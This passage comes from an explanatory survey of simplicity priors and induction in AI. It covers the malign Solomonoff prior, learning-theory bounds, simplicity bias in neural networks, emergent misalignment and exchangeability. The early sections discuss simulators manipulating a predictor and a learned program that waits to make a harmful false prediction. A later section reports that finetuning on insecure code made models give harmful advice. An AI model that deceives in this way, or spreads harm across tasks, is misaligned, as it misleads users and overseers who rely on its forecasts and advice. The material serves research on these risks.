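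In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai supposes that both universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. A civilisation in one universe runs a trillion copies of the other, with hidden machinery that can change events. Each copy takes about as many bits to locate as the original, so together the copies outweigh it. The argument assumes that civilisations fairly often develop such technology and want to use it this way.

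### Whether the inhabitants could succeed

The inhabitants cannot see which part of their universe the program reads, so they have to guess. They may also be unable to influence the simplest places to read. In the Game of Life, for example, a simple program might start reading a cell at step zero, long before there is any life. According to Xu, Christiano replies that the plain program also has to start reading at an awkward place and time. The inhabitants' program has to be simple only in comparison with others that predict equally well. Xu adds that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a late starting time need not make the program much longer. Wyeth, crediting the researcher Abram Demski, is less sure and thinks that intelligent life would probably have to evolve fairly quickly.

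The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), denies the premise that the inhabitants could work out what to write. They live inside a computer program, so they cannot compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone using it. They can study only people who use a computable substitute. Those people would want answers in a reasonable time, so their method would favour fast programs and give little weight to one that has to simulate whole galaxies before it produces an answer. The inhabitants could therefore influence only the ideal prior, whose use they cannot predict.

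The method they are studying also runs many programs, including the one they live in, so their simulation of it has to contain a slower copy of themselves. By the time the simulation shows which of their actions affected the forecast, that action would be far in their past. nostalgebraist allows that they might avoid this problem by reasoning about the future without simulating it step by step.

One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what will make officials trust an expert without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that approximation may be less reliable here, because the inhabitants have to approximate a method that contains other inhabitants making their own approximations, and the errors could grow at each level. The commenter pointed out that chess programs play well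 even when they treat moves far ahead as random. Neither side had a formal model, so the disagreement remains open.

### Whether they would have a motive

Even if manipulation were possible, it would use computing power that the inhabitants could spend on other things they value. Xu replies that they could make a single study of how people use the prior and apply the results to many universes, but concedes that this would take more computing power if those people's decisions depended on precise historical details.

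Different civilisations would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests that the simplest universe could dominate any given version of the prior, because a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. If a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could agree to interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, but they would have to trust one another without communicating.

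nostalgebraist also questions whether anyone would want to start. If the inhabitants are themselves trying to work out which universe they live in, they are as exposed to manipulation as their targets. They might reason that others like them will make the same choice, and that everyone would be better off if nobody interfered. A commenter replied that some universes might contain powerful but naive decision makers, who would be worth deceiving. So the premise about motive depends on how many such decision makers there are, and on whether civilisations care what happens in universes they can never visit. Wyeth suspects that caring very much about this would be a philosophical mistake.

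### How long the influence could last

The regret bound limits the total damage. If the plain program is 500 bits long, the predictor's log loss can exceed that program's by at most 500 bits. A forecast that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a billion adds about 30 bits to the log loss, so the predictor can make at most 16 such errors. In the example in the table, the first false forecast would add about 32 bits and immediately rule out the simulators who made it. But people might already have acted on that forecast, and the bound doesn't control when the errors happen.

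Wyeth argues that the influence should also fade even without a false forecast. Simulators have to specify when to interfere, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As these moments pass without incident, the predictor learns that it probably isn't in that kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and the simulators might keep some influence around important decisions. Wei Dai's comment, written before Wyeth made this argument, describes how simulators could avoid this decline. They could stop each simulation soon after interfering and use the computing power for a new copy, based on a history in which nothing has gone wrong, so that the combined weight of the simulations would not have to fall.

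### Changing the prior

The speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Xu describes the penalty as the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling adds one bit. A program that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps gets a penalty of 300 bits, while one that takes 2⁴⁰ steps gets 40. This counts heavily against a universe that has to evolve life before that life can simulate other universes.

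It also counts against the plain program, which simulates our universe. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that limits program length and running time and has a similar regret bound against any program within those limits. Another commenter objected that the limits would usually exclude the program that simulates our universe, leaving programs that predict well without describing how the world works. One of these might be a learning procedure with its own goals, and the bound wouldn't stop it from waiting to make a false prediction until doing so served those goals.

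Xu reports a related argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program can solve a problem by searching for another program and then running it. Finding a fast program may take longer than finding a slow one, so even a speed prior can favour a search that produces slow, inefficient computation. Bricman (2022), in *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, points out that a speed prior can also favour bad behaviour directly, because it may take less time to work out what people would superficially approve of than what they would want after more thought.

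Xu also considers choosing the universal machine in a way that depends on very precise historical data. Simulators would then need a lot of computation to predict which version of the prior people will use, and would lose the advantage of targeting a version that favours them. This approach fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if civilisations can coordinate across the different versions.

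### What the preference assumes about the observer

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, denies that the problem depends on Solomonoff's prior. In the paper's story, people ask a truthful machine whether, ten years later, their president will approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. The machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because simulations of such moments are easy to run. It then works out which choice the simulators are likely to want and predicts that the president will approve of that choice.

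Matolcsi attributes the problem mainly to the question being asked. A decision in the original universe may affect many planets, while the same decision in a brief simulation affects very little. People should therefore weigh each possibility by both its probability and how much depends on it. A high probability of being in a simulation would then have little effect on the advice.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the concern to trained predictors. It warns that a model might assign a high prior probability to its training data coming from a simulation, and that future AIs could run such simulations to influence it. The risk depends on how the model represents the sources of its data, which the paper calls "cameras". If the model is very uncertain about how they work, it may assign significant probability to their being simulated.

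The argument rests on thought experiments and is far from demonstrating a fault in a working system. Both Matolcsi and Wyeth doubt that the problem matters much in practice. In a review published below Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem is more general and could affect any system that favours simple explanations, treats hypotheses as direct accounts of its own observations, and can reason well enough about other possible universes. She expects that a speed prior would not remove it.

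Wyeth traces the weakness to an assumption about observers. Solomonoff induction treats its data as if they could come from anywhere, even a random dust cloud, and does not include the assumption that a computer is processing them. People know that anything making predictions about the universe is part of it, so they need no special explanation for finding themselves in a brain rather than a rock. Without that knowledge, it looks like a remarkable coincidence that the data come from a decision maker's camera, and simulators who care about decision makers seem to explain it. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God must exist because it would otherwise be so unlikely for someone to be a conscious being. In this argument, halving a program's weight for each extra bit works as a belief about where observers are found, though a designer who chose that rule would probably not think of it that way.

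## Simplicity in learning theory and in trained neural networks

Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight, but its theorems don't show that this leads to better predictions. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, does connect a kind of simplicity with success on new cases. This simplicity is a property of the hypothesis class, the set of rules from which a learner chooses, and a simple class can contain arbitrarily complicated rules.

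### Why a small class limits error

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) imagines a conservation project that counts the sea bass in a river. An underwater camera photographs whatever swims past, and someone labels a batch of the pictures by hand. A program looks for a rule that picks out sea bass by the size of the object and the brightness of the picture. A rule's training error is the share of labelled pictures it gets wrong. Its true error is its chance of getting a new picture wrong, assuming that new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. The program can measure only the training error, so relying on its rule for new pictures requires a reason to expect the two errors to be close.

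Suppose a rule has a true error of 2 per cent. The chance that it labels 1,000 pictures correctly is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. If the program can choose from 2²⁰ rules (about a million), the chance that any rule this bad fits all the pictures is at most about a million times greater, or roughly 0.2 per cent. With 2³⁰⁰ rules, the same multiplication gives no useful limit, and a bad rule may well fit by luck.

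In general, a rule with a true error above ε fits m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class contains |H| rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the designer will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all the examples has a true error of at most ε. For 1,000 examples and a δ of 5 per cent, ε is 1.7 per cent for a class of 2²⁰ rules and 21 per cent for a class of 2³⁰⁰. For a class of 2²⁰⁰⁰ rules, ε is above 100 per cent, so the bound gives no information about the true error.

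The formula depends on how many rules there are, not on what they look like. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in a short note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. For n examples, Shalizi allows about n/ln n rules, most of them so far down the list of all programs that they must be very long. With 1,000 examples, that is about 145 rules, and the formula limits their true error to 0.8 per cent. The limit would be the same for a randomly chosen set of 145 rules.

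Many classes are infinite, such as the class of all straight lines that could divide the sea bass from the rest. For these, learning theorists use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line produces, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has a guarantee like the one above for every source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

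Counting adjustable parameters would be a poor substitute for VC dimension. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern.

### A case for simplicity that does not assume a simple world

Sterkenburg uses these results in what he calls a means-ends argument. Designers should want a guarantee that training error indicates true error. They can have one only if the hypothesis class is simple, so they should keep it simple. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If every rule in the class is bad, the training error will probably be high, and the designer will find out.

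Taken to its extreme, this advice would mean choosing a class with a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. Choosing a small class also requires the strong assumption that one of its few rules is good. People who build machine-learning systems often know too little about a problem to assume that.

Sterkenburg therefore extends the argument to regularization, the practice of trading some fit to the data for simplicity. The designer arranges a large class as a series of smaller ones, for example polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. The learner picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty is

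√[(d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m]

Here d is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the rule, and w is the weight the designer gives that class before seeing the data.

Sterkenburg considers a series of 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ is 5 per cent. Ignoring the constant, a learner that uses the largest class without a penalty has an error margin of 0.101. With the penalty, the margin is 0.057 if the best rule belongs to the 25th class, and 0.104 if it belongs only to the 100th. The penalty can therefore nearly halve the margin, at the risk of widening it by about 2 per cent. Sterkenburg calls this "luckiness" reasoning. An unlucky designer will probably notice, because the learner will choose a rule from late in the series or one with a high training error.

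The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity only stand in for facts about the domain. On his view, starting with low-degree curves works where the processes that produce them are stronger or more probable. Sterkenburg replies by quoting the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says that a strategy can be clever or stupid, but not true or false. Penalizing complexity can therefore be clever even if the designer doesn't know whether the truth is simple.

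Sterkenburg also proves that a learner that only minimizes training error cannot have this kind of guarantee for a class with an infinite VC dimension. In the proof, a third of the labels are wrong on average, and the learner copies too many of the mistakes. He acknowledges he has not shown that every method with the guarantee must penalize complexity. Cross-validation, which compares candidate rules on held-out data, may be an exception.

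The argument justifies choosing some order in advance and penalizing the later classes, but it doesn't justify any particular order. Someone who put bizarre rules first would get the same guarantee. Choosing an order is still a bet about the domain, though in Sterkenburg's example a bad bet does little harm and is likely to be noticed.

### Herrmann's anti-Occam objection

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to support a preference for simple individual hypotheses. It applies to "Occam algorithms", which must find a hypothesis that fits all m examples and has a short description. If the target rule takes ℓ bits to describe, the algorithm's answer may take up to ℓᶜ × mᵅ bits, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. Because α is less than 1, the maximum length grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose ℓ is 20, c is 1 and α is 1/2. With 10,000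 examples, the answer can have up to 2,000 bits, and the finite-class formula limits its true error to 14 per cent. With a million examples, the answer can have up to 20,000 bits, but the error limit falls to 1.4 per cent.

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues that the theorem doesn't support Occam's razor. The proof uses only the number of hypotheses the algorithm considers. Herrmann replaces the simplest hypotheses with an equal number of the most complex ones and proves a very similar theorem. By the same reasoning, this theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complexity.

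*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) describes another part of Herrmann's argument before replying to it. The target is unknown, so it may not be among the simple hypotheses. Herrmann concludes that Occam algorithms rely on an unstated assumption that the class contains other hypotheses similar enough to the target to fit the data. If that is true, the complex hypotheses should do as well as the simple ones.

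The physicists Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that there may be no "most complex" hypotheses to choose, because in many languages someone can always write a longer description of a rule. Keeping only the shortest description of each rule would solve this, but finding it is computationally infeasible for some classes of rules.

Their more important reply is that the target always falls within the limit ℓᶜ × mᵅ, which is never less than ℓ, so an Occam algorithm does not need Herrmann's similarity assumption. A learner that considers an equal number of hypotheses from some other set has to know which set contains the target. Description length has a natural minimum, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can start there and raise the limit until it includes the target.

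However, they agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They regard description length as a practical way to order hypotheses, and accept that other measures with a lowest value could in principle do the same. They also quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

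The reply shows that Occam algorithms are useful, but it does not refute Herrmann's main conclusion. It also does not settle which language to use, and the learner needs more examples if the target has a long description in the chosen language. Keinath-Esmail and Louis add that the language can affect whether learning is practical. For one family of logical formulas, finding a formula of the same form that fits the data is as hard as a colouring problem known to be very difficult. A fast method exists if the learner may write its answer in a different form.

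### Networks that can fit anything

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign interpolation. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical guarantees of learning theory can't account for it.

Their main evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and others replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones. Common networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, though they failed on new images because the random labels contained no pattern to learn. If training could reach only a small class of rules, the networks would have struggled to fit random labels. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels, even without the usual forms of regularization.

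Noise in the labels makes the problem worse. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule has a true error of 10 per cent. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its true error is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has.

Many researchers answer that training selects a simple rule from the many that fit. Suppose a model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. It is trained on one example, in which both features are 1 and the correct output is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit, including 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at zero, it changes them equally and stops at 1 and 1, which has the smallest sum of squares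 of any pair that fits. In a new case where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the weights 1 and 1 predict 1, while 5 and −3 predict 5.

Some researchers call this preference for small weights a form of Occam's razor. Others say the same of a preference for smooth functions or functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern classes of rules, and that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule. In their view, calling these preferences "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

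The assumption also depends on how the designer describes the problem. If the designer records the second feature in smaller units, so that its value in the example is 10 instead of 1, the smallest weights that fit become about 0.02 and 0.2. For the new case, with a first feature of 1 and a second of 0, the model then predicts about 0.02 instead of 1. The change of units has changed which rule is "simplest", even though the world and the training method are the same.

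Sterkenburg and colleagues consider a possible exception. Some theorems bound the error of an individual trained network if it is compressible. These theorems start from a prior over networks, and the bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under that prior. That depends on the data, so the theorems still need an assumption about the problem.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim that the world is simple hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but the claim was meant to explain that success. People may also make data simpler by how they collect and sort it, although this can explain less about text from the internet, which people do little to prepare. A more modest approach is to look for assumptions that suit particular kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue, for example, that real-world images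 have statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues report that the simplicity bias of one common type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

On this evidence, a preference for simple individual rules is an assumption about the domain, and it is harder to check than the assumption in regularization. A regularized learner that ranks hypotheses badly for the problem will often have a high training error, but a network that can fit any training data will have a training error near zero whether or not its preference suits the problem. The designer has to test the preference on held-out data, and the test is useful only if those data resemble the cases the system will later be used on.

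*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that betting on simplicity is especially risky for hard problems. A simple rule may rely on a superficial feature that works on the training data and even on held-out data, but fails when people use the system elsewhere. For instance, if nearly every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background" will look like a good rule for finding cows. The paper recommends being suspicious of easy solutions to hard problems. It uses a small network to look for them, on the grounds that whatever a small network can learn is probably a shortcut.

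### The preference in a network's starting weights

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured which functions networks tend to compute before training. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes-or-no answer. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a list of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

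The researchers 100 million times gave random weights to a network with ten layers of 40 units, and each time recorded which function it computed. They estimated each function's complexity using a standard measure of how much its list of 128 bits could be compressed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. If all functions had been equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice.

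How fast the probability falls with complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), a function of complexity 100 is 2⁸⁰ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are 2⁸⁰ times as many of them, so the two groups are equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the complex group is 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as the simple one.

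Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the preference for simple functions by varying the standard deviation of the random weights. When it was 1, the functions at each level of complexity had almost the same total probability. When it was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network was far more likely to compute one of those.

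They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The network with the narrow spread made far fewer test errors than the one with the wide spread when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Most possible functions are complex, so a preference for simple functions does not match them.

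The experiment also helps show where the preference comes from. The researchers took the probability of each complexity level under random weights and multiplied it by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. In this small setting, the architecture and starting weights account for most of the preference, and gradient descent adds little. Mingard and colleagues expect training to matter more in systems such as GPT-4.

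The researchers found a similar pattern in two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. Networks made more errors on new images when their starting weights were more widely spread or when they had more layers. When the researchers corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the digit labels, the more simplicity-biased network lost some of its advantage. These networks were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same explanation is that their results resemble those of the smaller system.

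An engineer who sets the spread of the starting weights probably doesn't mean to express a belief about the world, but in this experiment that one number greatly affected the network's predictions for inputs it had never seen. The experiment doesn't explain why a preference for compressible functions suits so much real data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think this is now the key question for AI: "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

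### Broad misbehaviour from narrow finetuning

A preference for simple solutions might also affect what a language model learns from finetuning. In emergent misalignment, finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model finetuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on other subjects. "Behave badly" is a shorter rule than "behave badly when writing code and behave well otherwise", and both fit the finetuning data. The broad rule may also need a smaller change to the model's weights and so be easier for training to reach.

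In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow finetuning task, hoping to replace the broad solution with one that fitted the examples equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong examples of such a solution, as one would expect if the broad solution is easier to reach. However, different schedules explore only a few of the possible routes to a solution, and a model's fit to its examples doesn't measure how simple its solution is.

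Other results in the same paper suggest a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on their test questions before the narrow finetuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Earlier training seems to have already influenced where the misbehaviour would appear, which fits Itzhak and colleagues' finding that language models' cognitive biases come mainly from before finetuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that finetuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for training and test prompts. Bad behaviour might therefore spread because the model represents the two kinds of prompt similarly, even if the broad rule is no simpler.

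*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow finetuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this quick recovery to response lengths in their data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

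The simplicity explanation predicts very little if response length also counts as a simple pattern, because it could then explain both a general turn towards harm and a reaction to the length of the examples. To test it properly, researchers would need to choose a measure of simplicity before finetuning, such as the size of the weight change each solution needs, and then check whether the models reach the solution that is simplest by that measure.

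### Expecting any one cause to be enough

Language models might also pick up assumptions about causes from human writing. Suppose two switches control a light. Either switch might be enough to turn it on, or both might be needed. In psychological experiments, adults have often found the first kind of rule much easier to recognize than the second. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that language models have the same tendency. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), describing this finding in more detail, says that the models reliably identified rules in which any one cause is enough but failed on rules that need several causes together, a pattern seen in adults but not in young children.

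*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compares adults and models on a task of this kind. A machine switches on when the right objects are on it. In the trials for models, two of the four objects are causes. Under the "any" rule, either cause switches the machine on, and under the "all" rule both are needed. Learners choose which combinations to test, then name the causes and the rule. The table shows how often they got everything right, based on 51 adults and 24 trials per model for each rule.

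| Learner | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Every learner did worse on the "all" rule, though for GPT-5 the difference was only two trials out of 24. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the table is weak evidence about the best current systems.

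The models may have absorbed a human bias, but the "all" rule is also harder to discover. Suppose a learner tests each of the four objects alone. Under the "any" rule, two of them switch the machine on, and the learner has the complete answer. Under the "all" rule, nothing happens, which leaves at least 11 explanations, because any set of two, three or four objects might be needed together. A learner with no bias would therefore need more tests for the "all" rule. Samiei and colleagues found that even the adults and models that succeeded needed more tests for it.

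The human bias is also less fixed than earlier experiments suggested. Under the "all" rule, 69 per cent of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched the results of someone else's tests. Some of the difficulty that psychologists attributed to adults seems to come from experiments in which people could only watch.

Simplicity doesn't obviously explain the models' difficulty either. "Any of A and B" and "all of A and B" are about equally long, so a preference for short descriptions wouldn't favour either unless the model's internal language made one shorter. A model that chose "any" when its observations fitted both rules equally well would be better evidence of a bias.

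Most models don't reason as people do on another kind of causal problem. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 language models with people on 11 tasks in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, either rain or a sprinkler can make grass wet. Someone who sees wet grass should think rain less likely after learning that the sprinkler was on. People tend to lower their estimate too little, and they tend to treat the two causes as related when they have no reason to. Most of the models showed neither bias, and they followed the stated rules more closely than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. So models trained on human writing do not pick up every human habit of causal reasoning, and a developer has to test for each one.

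## Treating past and future cases as interchangeable

The guarantees of statistical learning theory depend on new cases coming from the same source as the old ones, a condition that appeared in the sea bass example. Researchers usually assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is a separate draw from the same unchanging source. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its members. In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) warns that the guarantees break down when this assumption is false.

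Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which a sequence meets for a reasoner if the order of the cases doesn't affect their joint probability. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) illustrates this with two urns. Someone chooses an urn at random and draws balls from it, replacing each ball before drawing the next. Suppose 90 per cent of the balls in urn A are black and 10 per cent of those in urn B. The first ball has a probability of 1/2 of being black. If it is black, the urn is probably A, and the probability that the second ball is black rises to 82 per cent. The draws are therefore not independent for someone who doesn't know which urn was chosen. But "black, then white" and "white, then black" each have a probability of 9 per cent, so the order doesn't matter.

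The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. For a sequence of n balls, of which k are black, the theorem gives

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the share of black balls in an imaginary urn, and p(θ) is the prior over the possible urns. The integral averages over all of them. A reasoner who thinks order is irrelevant will therefore make the same predictions as someone who believes the cases are i.i.d. draws from an unknown source. The first reasoner doesn't have to believe that such a source exists.

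If draws are i.i.d. and the reasoner knows the distribution they come from, past draws contain no information about the next one. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) makes this point and adds that exchangeability is what allows a reasoner to learn. Learning theorists can still assume i.i.d. data because their learner doesn't know the distribution, and their guarantees hold whatever that distribution is.

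*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) notes that de Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose a bag contains one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without putting the first back. The two orders are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. But drawing with replacement from a randomly chosen urn could not give the same probabilities, because it always leaves some chance of getting the same colour twice.

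### What an exchangeable prior learns

Suppose someone has seen 100 ravens, all black, and began with equal probability on every value of θ from 0 to 1. The probability of 100 black ravens is the integral of θ¹⁰⁰, which is 1/101, and the probability of 101 is 1/102. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next raven is black, which is 101/102, or about 99 per cent. This is Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of the n ravens seen so far were black. The frequency-based predictor in Putnam's argument used the same formula.

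Exchangeability permits learning but doesn't guarantee it. A prior that assigns probability 1 to θ = 1/2, as for a fair coin, is also exchangeable. This is the equal-probability prior from the oatmeal example, so even after 100 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is still 1/2.

A small doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the reasoner gives the fair coin a probability of 99 per cent and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over all values of θ. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is about 70 per cent, and after 100 it is about 99 per cent.

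Exchangeability also explains why the predictor in Putnam's argument never learned the alternating sequence. After 0101010101, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/12, or one half, that the next digit is 1. An exchangeable prior can't detect the alternation, because it gives this sequence the same probability as 0000011111. Collecting more data won't help, since the rule uses only the total numbers of 0s and 1s.

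A reasoner can avoid this problem by assuming a different symmetry. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, treat exchangeability as one symmetry among several. Another is that a process stays the same when shifted by a fixed number of steps. Suppose the reasoner treats cases in odd-numbered places as interchangeable only with one another, and does the same for cases in even-numbered places. The next case is the eleventh, and all five earlier cases in odd-numbered places were 0. Applying Laplace's rule to those five gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, that the next case is 0. The data and the rule are the same as before, but the reasoner has made a different judgement about which cases are alike.

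### Does exchangeability answer Hume?

Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms think that de Finetti's theorem provides much of the answer to Hume's problem, according to Schwarz's *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, which discusses the version in a book by Skyrms and Persi Diaconis. On this account, anyone whose probabilities have a suitable symmetry must expect past frequencies to continue. They don't need a separate principle that nature is uniform, because this expectation follows from the symmetry and the laws of probability. Symmetries weaker than full exchangeability, like the one for odd and even places, can have the same effect.

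Schwarz objects that the laws of probability don't require anyone to assume the right symmetry. His example adapts Goodman's "grue". Call a raven "blight" if it is one of the first 100 and black, or a later one and white. Someone who treats the ravens as exchangeable with respect to blight can apply Laplace's rule too. If the first 100 ravens are all black, they are all blight, so the next is blight, and therefore white, with a probability of 101/102. This person also expects past frequencies to continue, but applies that expectation to blight instead of blackness.

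According to Schwarz, Skyrms would probably reply that such a person is irrational only from our point of view. Schwarz regards this as giving in to scepticism. He thinks the evidence for human-caused climate change makes it irrational to be confident that greenhouse gases have no effect, even for someone whose probabilities are consistent. A solution to the problem of induction would have to explain why.

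Schwarz does see a practical reason for symmetry. Someone who expects to observe 1,000 ravens, each black or white, would need to track 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but with exchangeable probabilities only the 1,001 possible totals. This helps explain why people and machines with limited memory treat cases as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they are. Schwarz's objection therefore defeats the claim that the theorem solves Hume's problem. The theorem still replaces a vague belief that nature is uniform with a precise judgement that order doesn't matter, which a designer can state and partly test.

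The same difficulty arises when engineers deploy a system because it passed a test on held-out data. Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that this decision relies on a human prediction that the conditions of use will resemble the test data. Learning theory can't justify that prediction without circularity, because its guarantees already assume that the data are i.i.d. or exchangeable.

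### Finite populations instead of a true distribution

Machine-learning researchers often write as if their data came from a "true distribution" that the system should try to recover. In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that no such distribution exists and that believing in one is especially misleading when the data are about people.

Höltgen and Williamson's main example is a lender predicting who will default. Suppose only three of its millions of borrowers have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable characteristics, and two of them happen to default. If the true distribution is just the record of the whole population, the "true" risk for such people is 2/3. Höltgen and Williamson doubt that anyone would want a system to learn this, or to refuse the next such applicant a loan because of it. The figure could also change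 completely if the record covered 20 years instead of ten. Adding more characteristics makes the problem worse, because eventually each group contains only one person.

They propose that researchers think instead about a finite population of actual cases, some of which the learner has seen. They then prove a version of the classical guarantee by counting the possible training sets. Let l be the number of training cases, h the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, and ε the largest acceptable gap between a rule's error on the training cases and its error on the rest. If there are at least as many remaining cases as training cases, the share of training sets for which any rule in the class exceeds this gap is less than

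9 × (2l)ʰ/h! × e^(−ε²l/4)

For straight lines (h = 3) and a gap of 10 percentage points, the bound is less than 2 in 100 million with 20,000 training cases. With 10,000 cases, it is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

This removes the true distribution, but a designer still has to assume that their training set isn't one of the unusual ones. Höltgen and Williamson note that giving every possible draw the same probability is a form of exchangeability. This assumption is reasonable if someone has drawn names from a list at random. It is much harder to defend when the population includes future cases, because a training set can contain only past ones.

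A finite population does make it easier to see how much a biased selection matters. Höltgen and Williamson use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in which N is the size of the population:

gap in average error = correlation × √((N − l)/l) × standard deviation of the errors

The correlation is between being in the sample and having a large error. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of a million people, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.3, and a sample contains 10,000 of them. If people the model gets right are slightly more likely to be in the sample, giving a correlation of −0.01, the sample will show an error rate of about 7 per cent instead of 10.

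Höltgen and Williamson accept that a true distribution is a useful idealization for dice, roulette wheels and other stable processes. They don't want researchers to abandon the idea altogether.

### The case for starting with i.i.d.

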